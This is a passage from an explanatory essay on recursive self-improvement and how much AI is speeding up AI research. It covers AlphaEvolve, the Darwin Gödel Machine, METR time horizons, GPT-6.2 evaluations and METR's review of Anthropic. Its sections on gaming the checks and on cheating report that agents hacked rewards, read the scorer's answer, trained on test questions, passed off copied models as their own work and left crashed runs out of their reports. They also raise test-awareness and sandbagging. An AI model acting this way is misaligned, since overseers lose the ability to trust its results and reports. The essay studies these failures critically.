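A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google supplied all these figures and chose which successes to publish.

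People still do much of the work. They choose the target and usually supply the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. Saying what they want can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

The Gemini models also stay the same while AlphaEvolve searches. A faster kernel makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, but it doesn't make that model better at finding faster kernels. Google could use the saved day for extra training, though 1% more training would probably make little difference.

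### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, aimed more directly at self-improvement. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaced his mathematical proofs with tests. They began with a simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

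1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The resulting agent attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

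Language is central to this loop. The agent describes a possible improvement in writing, then follows its own description.

After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task, using a language model to pick the best one.

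Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the most important result for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents. The improvements also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

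The headline numbers may overstate the progress. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a bare agent, which left plenty of easy improvements to find. The best evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source human-designed agent on SWE-bench but fell short of the best closed ones. On Polyglot, the winning agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate progress in this way.

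The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the language model that powered them, the rules for choosing parents, or the benchmarks that measured success. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for later because it would take a lot of computing power. Even without retraining, a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Later systems have removed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system from the same year that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *SIA* (2026) presents a system that can change its language model's weights, the numbers set during training. In one test, the gains from changing the surrounding code shrank until progress stalled, and the system then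 switched to changing the weights.

To close the loop, the system would also have to choose what to improve, tell whether it had succeeded, and build the improvement into a new model that was better at choosing and judging improvements. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who had recently completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, said that people still decide which part of the code to improve and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, who helped to create the Darwin Gödel Machine, thinks solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining, but he gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five.

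### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Fifteen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce any number of ideas.

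Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which five would work, and enough chips to test 20. If it chooses at random, it will find one good idea on average. A researcher whose choices are three times as likely to succeed will find three. Faster coding wouldn't close this gap, because the shortage of chips limits how many ideas the team can test.

Taste is a problem for the second premise because much of it is missing from the written record of research. Papers seldom mention the experiments that failed, or the hunch that made someone give up on an idea after two days. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that a few ideas have most of the impact, while models tend to learn what is typical. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptions.

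There are three decent replies. First, when experiments take few resources, a system can test so many ideas that it needs much less taste. AlphaEvolve works a bit like this, and a professor in the same interviews expected a "humongous search" over design choices to automate much of what AI researchers do. Second, AI companies have records that never appear in papers, such as failed runs, code reviews and internal discussions, and could train models on them. Third, experiments eventually show which ideas were good, so models can learn from the outcomes. Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that models sometimes beat human experts at predicting which ideas will work.

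None of these replies fully answers the objection for large experiments, which are too expensive to run by the thousand and provide few outcomes to learn from. But a lack of taste is a much bigger obstacle to full automation than to faster research, because a model with poor taste could still do most of the middle tasks in the table. The researcher would get her answer about duplicates sooner, then decide for herself what to study next.

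### Gaming the checks

The third premise depends on higher scores meaning better work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, including tricks the designers didn't foresee. An agent rewarded for lowering the error on unseen text could add some of that text to the training data. The score would improve, but the model would be no better at predicting any other text.

This is called reward hacking, and Weston and Foerster list it among the open problems for models that learn from their own outputs. Chan and colleagues say today's systems already sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In a self-improvement loop the damage could build up, because each flawed judgement would help shape the next system.

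Developers can respond by hiding some of the tests and checking whether gains carry over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested their best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, which had not been used to develop it, and it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The gain was much smaller when they tested their best Polyglot agent on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20% to 24.5%. These results are good evidence that the agents had learned something general about coding, but much weaker evidence that they could judge a research proposal.

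Tests of research ability have a related weakness. In 2025, Charles Foster of METR told Transformer that the tasks in one of its benchmarks were self-contained and easy to check, which left a big gap between the benchmark and real AI R&D. High scores on such tests are therefore a better guide to the middle rows of the table than to the first two or the last.

### Can a text predictor have new ideas?

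Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong, a 1,000-word answer has only about a 37% chance of avoiding such an error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

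The first argument applies less to AI research than to plumbing, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers. Schmidhuber told Schlak that the true leap in intelligence will come when AI can navigate the real world, but he has a later stage in mind, in which robots build more robots. The second argument rests on the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. An agent that runs its code can try again when it gets an error message, though this helps only with mistakes that produce some visible sign.

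François Chollet, another prominent sceptic, distinguishes skill at familiar tasks from the ability to learn new ones efficiently. A model trained on millions of programs may write an ordinary training script very well and still fail when a problem requires an unfamiliar approach.

AlphaEvolve is evidence that language models can at least help find things nobody knew. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. The evaluator threw out the models' bad suggestions and the search built on the good ones, so the models didn't need to produce a brilliant idea in one go.

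But people had chosen those problems, and each had a way to score the answers. Finding a better solution to a well-posed problem is different from realising that the field has been asking the wrong question. How much this difference matters depends on how far AI can advance through many small improvements. If progress needs a major new idea every few years, human researchers may remain essential for longer than the argument from text and code implies.

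### The case for joint improvement

Weston and Foerster, both at Meta when they wrote their paper, think AI companies should stop aiming for systems that improve themselves without people. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers train AI specifically to do research with people and each side makes the other better. Companies would build benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, much as they have for coding.

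Weston and Foerster expect joint research by people and AI to be faster for now because the two are good at different things. They point out that past breakthroughs often combined new data with new methods, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network transformed image recognition. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding such combinations, so a good collaborator could save them a lot of time. Weston and Foerster also think joint work would be safer, because people could monitor and steer it, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

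Foerster himself co-wrote *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper on automating research from start to finish. He and Weston now contrast systems of that kind with their own approach, which aims for better research rather than more papers.

Weston and Foerster's claim about safety is easier to accept than their claim about speed. A person who understands each step may catch a mistake, but only if the system doesn't produce work faster than anyone can review it. They support the claim about speed with examples rather than a measured comparison between joint and autonomous research. AlphaEvolve fits their view fairly well, since experts supply the goal and the evaluator while the system searches through far more programs than the experts could.

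The advantage may also be temporary. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Once waiting for human advice slows the work more than the advice improves it, a company racing its competitors will be tempted to stop waiting. One professor told Field and colleagues that at that stage companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

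## How much AI research can AI systems do alone?

Companies will take people out of AI research only if AI systems can do the work without them. The best evidence comes from controlled tests, in which an agent gets a task and a budget and works without help until it submits the result. Chan and colleagues conclude that the best systems now complete AI R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds. Nearly all of this progress is on tasks with a clear goal and a quick way to score the answer. The evidence on open-ended research is thin and mostly discouraging.

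### Tasks measured in human time

METR, the evaluation non-profit, tracks progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers collect software and research tasks, pay skilled people to do many of them, and record how long they take. They then run a model on the same tasks several times and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

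P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *k* is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter of that length, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% means a 3-hour horizon at 80%. These hours are the time a person would need for the task, and an agent may finish it in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. In March it corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The January figures imply that the 50% horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later estimated a doubling time of a little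 over four months for METR's 80% horizon.

The words "at least" matter because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of the 16-hour tasks, and the suite contains almost nothing longer. Its 50% horizon must then be longer than almost every task in the suite. The formula gives 64 hours if *k* is 1 but only 32 hours if *k* is 2, and a handful of results on the longest tasks can shift the estimate of *k*. To fix this, METR needs longer tasks, and it has to pay an expert for days of work on each one to find out how long it takes.

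Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. A rough calculation gives a similar date. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, roughly five doublings above 16 hours. Starting in March 2026, five doublings would end in late 2027 if each takes four months, or in early 2029 if each takes seven. This assumes that a three-month project is just a longer version of a two-day task, which may well be false. Over three months, a researcher has time to discover that the original question was a bad one, which a test with a fixed goal never requires.

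Even on short tasks, AI-written code can pass its tests and still not be usable. In 2025 METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff reviewed the passing code and found that all of it needed further work. Common problems included missing documentation and poor test coverage.

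Whether AI agents or human experts do better also depends on how much time they have. For *RE-Bench* (2024), METR set seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a kernel run faster, and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried things very quickly but gained less from extra time. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the point at which people overtake agents has surely moved. A claim that AI beats experts at research engineering still means little without the number of hours each side had.

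### Making training faster

One of the most direct tests of self-improvement is to ask a model to speed up another model's training. OpenAI used such a test for GPT-6.2. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's report on safety tests, came out on 17 November 2026 and covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work.

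Each model had to rewrite and optimise the training process for a small language model, using short experiments on an H100, a type of Nvidia chip. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that Astra cut the baseline training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%.

The gap is surprising because OpenAI reports that Sol scores within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. If both sets of figures are right, speeding up training takes some ability that this benchmark doesn't measure. It may be a better sense of which changes to try, or more persistence when the first few fail.

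A cut of 43% is hard to interpret without knowing how inefficient the starting program was. In a public contest that began in 2024, volunteers competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed level of performance on eight H100s. They reduced the time from 45 minutes to less than three. The first few minutes were fairly easy to cut, but later improvements were a matter of seconds. Cutting 43% from the contest's latest record would therefore be much more impressive than cutting 43% from a neglected program. The reported figures also compare one model with another, not with a human engineer given the same chip and the same number of hours. A technique that speeds up training for a small model may do nothing for a large one, whose training runs across thousands of chips and has different bottlenecks.

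OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra is the first model at this level it has released to outside users. The version of GPT-6.2 released to paying ChatGPT users a few days later, on 23 November, also meets the threshold, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

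The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "High" as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It placed full automation of AI R&D at the next level, "Critical". Geekweek likewise takes the "High" rating to mean that the model can help speed up AI research but still needs human supervision. OpenAI had made a similar claim in September, when it announced an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

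An assistant at this level still can't do some of the work a good engineer can. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging is a revealing test because the engineer starts with a symptom, such as a model that trains normally for a week and then gets worse, and doesn't know in advance which part of the system to check.

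### Turning a base model into an assistant

RSI Arena, a benchmark from October 2026, tests a larger part of AI research. Ten frontier agents each received a budget for experiments and a base model, which is a model that has only been pre-trained. They had to turn it into a working assistant by finding or writing training data, choosing a training method, running it and checking the result.

All ten produced a working assistant, therandomarchivist reports. GPT-6 Astra trained the best one, which closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference model already trained to follow instructions. For example, if the base model scores 20 points on a test and the reference model scores 70, an agent whose model scores 58 has gained 38 of the 50 points available, or 76%.

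This is a strong result for work done without a person involved at each step. Agents did much worse in a similar test from earlier in the year, *PostTrainBench* (2026), where they had ten hours on a single H100 to improve a small base model. The best agent averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions. The two tests use different models, budgets and scoring, so the difference in results doesn't establish a trend.

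Both tests measure how closely agents can match something people have already built. Developers have published many recipes for turning a base model into an assistant, and the agents presumably learned from many of them in training. An agent that closed 100% of the gap would only match the reference model. To build a better successor, an agent would have to improve on the best existing model without a recipe to follow.

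AI agents can already do some AI research alone when the target is narrow. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent could concentrate on that one test, while Google had to make its model good at many things.

### Choosing what to try

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested a model's research taste by asking which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better on a given set of benchmarks. A pair might be two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. Random guessing would score 50%. The test used 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended, to prevent it from recalling the answers.

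Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and connected it to a literature search tool. On the full test set, this system picked the winner 77% of the time. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while 25 human experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model for most purposes but without this training, also did no better than chance on the full set.

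So in 2025 models didn't acquire this skill just by becoming more capable in general, but a fairly modest amount of training could teach it to them. This supports the reply that AI companies could use their own records of experiments to teach models taste. However, both ideas in each pair had appeared in a published paper, whereas researchers ordinarily choose among ideas most of which will never work. Accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI system had proposed.

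Coming up with ideas is a separate skill, and proposals alone can be a misleading measure of it. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto at Stanford, more than 100 language researchers wrote or reviewed research ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from AI, rated the AI ideas as more novel. The group then asked 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, each spending over 100 hours, and had others review the finished projects. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports that the scores of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas. The AI proposals had looked good partly because nobody had tried them yet, so tests that score only written proposals will tend to overrate the models.

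TasteVal, a 2026 benchmark of experimental judgement, has produced two very different estimates of how fast models are improving. Performance has recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on experimental compute, therandomarchivist reports. It doubles every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose last year's agent needed 16 training runs to reach a certain result, and this year's agent needs eight because it wastes fewer runs on bad ideas. Measured by compute, the new agent is twice as good. But if both agents get 16 runs, the new one reaches the old result after eight and spends the rest looking for further gains, which are harder to find, so its final result is better but by much less than a factor of two.

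Suppose quality grows in proportion to compute raised to some power *a*. An agent that uses compute twice as efficiently then improves quality by a factor of 2^*a*, and the doubling time for quality is the doubling time for compute divided by *a*. Three months and 14.6 months fit together if *a* is about 0.2. On that assumption, doubling the quality of a result takes about 30 times as much compute, and both figures can be true of the same agents. (The three-month figure also covers only the recent past, so it may owe something to a lucky run of new models.)

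Which estimate to use depends on the question. The compute measure matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, because an agent that needs half as many runs frees half of that compute for other work. Final quality is more relevant to predicting how much better the next model will be, and it is improving much more slowly. Quoting only the three-month figure makes it look as if research taste will soon stop being an obstacle.

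### Cheating and incomplete reports

Every score above depends on the agent having done the task it was set. In 2025 METR found that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at the *RE-Bench* problems. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned it. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished assistant and submitted it as their own work.

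Examiners can catch tricks like these by reading the logs, but they then have to decide how to score them. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have done the work without cheating, but it is better than counting them as successes, because a laboratory can't use a training method that consists of copying someone else's model.

Smaller lapses in honesty are harder to catch and may matter more in research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the GPT-6.2 card reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. An agent might say that a new method improved results without mentioning that two of the five runs crashed. A program that scores only the final model would not detect the omission, but a colleague who planned the next month's experiments around that report could waste the month.

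The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. This makes test results less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use or do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises sandbagging as a worry when discussing the card's biology tests. Nothing in the training-speed results suggests it, but a low score is now weaker evidence that a model can't do something than it was a few years ago.

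### From a question to a finished paper

The hardest test is to give an agent a whole project and have experts judge the result. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, tried this with a successor to the 2024 system that Foerster helped to create. As Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the new system proposes ideas on a broad topic, checks them against the literature, and writes code for experiments. It runs many variations, keeps developing the promising ones, and then makes the figures and writes the paper.

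The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a training method had failed to help, which suited the workshop's focus on negative results.

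Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, and the result doesn't support a much stronger claim. People chose the three papers from a larger set the system had written. Workshops accept most submissions, and Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which rejects most of its submissions. The accepted paper also credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong authors. Still, the system had gone from a broad topic to a paper that three reviewers were willing to accept.

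In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reported a tougher test, called shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that were written for NeurIPS, another leading conference, and were not yet public. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credits to answer the questions and write up the results. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the agents' versions.

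This design avoids several problems with other tests. The agents could not have seen the answers in training, there was no scoring program to trick, and the judges knew the subject very well. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar, so the failure wasn't limited to one company's model.

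The agents could build and run experiments, so they must have failed mostly at the rest of the work, including deciding which experiments would settle the question, noticing when a result has a more ordinary explanation, and claiming no more than the data support. These parts also have the fewest automatic checks.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if agents could satisfy such judges half the time, both papers would be rejected a quarter of the time. The judges may also have been hard to please, since each had already answered the question in their own way. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both released stronger models since July.

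More time might also have helped, since six days is short for work that usually takes a human team months. But the agents in *RE-Bench* gained less from extra hours than people did, and an agent that misreads its results on the second day could easily spend the other four refining work based on that mistake.

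## How much has AI sped up AI development so far?

An agent that can't produce an acceptable paper on its own may still save a research team weeks of work. Common measures of this help are the amount of code AI writes, estimated uplift (how much more each person gets done with AI than without it), and how quickly a company's models improve. At Anthropic in 2026, code output had risen about eightfold, staff guessed that AI made them about twelve times as productive, and the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

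### Code, people and pace

The share of code that AI writes is the least informative figure. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code. If the staff still write as much as they used to, the company now produces five times as much code. If AI is writing code that the staff would otherwise have written, the company may produce no more than before.

The total amount of code is a slightly more useful measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, the uplift from coding agents alone is above 2 in all the standard economic models he tried. He says some of his colleagues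 disagree.

A simple model gives a similar figure. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to *C*^*a* × *T*^(1−*a*), where *C* is the code she produces, *T* is everything else she does and *a* is the weight of coding in her job. If *T* stays the same and *C* rises eightfold, her output rises by a factor of 8^*a*, which is 2 if coding counts for a third of the job and about 2.8 if it counts for half. This result depends heavily on the new code being as useful as the old, and agents may write more code than a job needs. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and a researcher for whom coding counts for a third gets only 1.6 times as much done.

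Making researchers much more productive doesn't necessarily make models improve much faster, because the researchers still share the same supply of chips. In the earlier example of a twelve-month cycle, coding eight times as fast made new models arrive only about 1.8 times as often.

Measuring how much AI has sped up AI development requires comparing the pace of development before and after researchers began using AI, then separating AI's contribution from that of other changes, such as increased hiring. METR tried to do both at Anthropic.

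### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, figures on computing power and headcount, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

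METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This lets researchers compare models released years apart, even though a test that was hard for the older model may be trivial for the newer one.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of the pace of improvement.

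The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in its report on a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

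Toby Ord thinks the same scores support a much smaller speedup. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains Ord's reasoning. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the trend line includes one such jump, the rest of it is less steep, and Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

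METR repeated its calculation with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of about 2. This makes it unlikely that one odd score produced the result. It is weaker evidence against Ord, because in only a year of data, a jump followed by ordinary progress can look much like a steeper line. Later models should help distinguish the two, and Ord's reading will become hard to defend if progress after Mythos continues at the new rate without another big increase in the size of the training run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and look so important only because Anthropic redacted the rest.

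### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute grew throughout, but that growth did not speed up in a way that would explain the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. Its best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

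If the earlier pace is 1, the measured pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72, or about 1.7. Other causes account for the remaining 0.18. The result is nearly the same if the effects multiply rather than add, since 1.9^0.8 is also about 1.7.

The choice of formula matters much less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The same adjustment reduces METR's 1.3 to 1.24, its 3 to 2.6, and Ord's 1.4 to about 1.3. The 80% is a guess about October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year, when AI's share was probably smaller. But all these figures compare the present with a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI, so a comparison with a laboratory that had never used AI would give a larger number.

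Some of the evidence for the 80% is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Others described early signs of AI contributing to research on its own.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, exactly when the line became steeper. The faster pace has lasted a year while Anthropic's use of AI kept growing, which is stronger evidence.

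Two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Naam cites their analysis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and notes that it does not settle how much AI contributed. The analysis conflicts with METR's estimate less than one might expect, because using agents takes chips and money, which are themselves inputs. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If that money speeds up research, both the spending and the AI caused the speed-up, since the same spending would have bought far less with worse agents.

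### What outsiders can't check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything not already public. METR could publish its conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

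Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially valuable and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Full publication might not have settled the matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence they had.

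The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models may be improving faster on them than on loosely defined work. METR says this could make its estimate too high. It also says the index could miss real progress, because the rise in mathematics scores has not sped up much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

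The size of the speed-up depends on the earlier pace as well as the present one, and METR thinks Anthropic may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. For example, if its models gained 10 points a year then and gain 19 now, its progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. But if 13 points a year would have been normal for a company in its position, its present pace is only about 1.5 times the normal one.

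This worry has some support, because Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies instead of with Anthropic's own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he ended up convinced by it.

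OpenAI's figures are also a reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's own estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is just 17% higher, even though its researchers use agents very heavily. The comparison is only a rough measure of any acceleration, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods.

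METR's result is also weak evidence about research done without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and McCandlish agrees that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. This is recursive self-improvement with people still in charge. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but that wouldn't show that the speed-up can sustain itself.

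### The line Anthropic drew

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By that point, the company plans to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

METR has twice criticised how Anthropic reported on AI's contribution to speeding up AI development. In May 2026, it first reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

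In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that it had not reached the threshold. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, separately from its eleven-week assessment, and concluded in November that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez reports that METR did the calculation with Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97.

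"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 the company was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. If a company waits to act until its best estimate reaches 2, there is about an even chance that the true figure is already higher. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by preparing to act at a lower figure.

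McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would share its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Around the end of the month, the company said in its IPO filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The filing committed Anthropic to evaluating the implications, but not to any particular response.

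### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the figure at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

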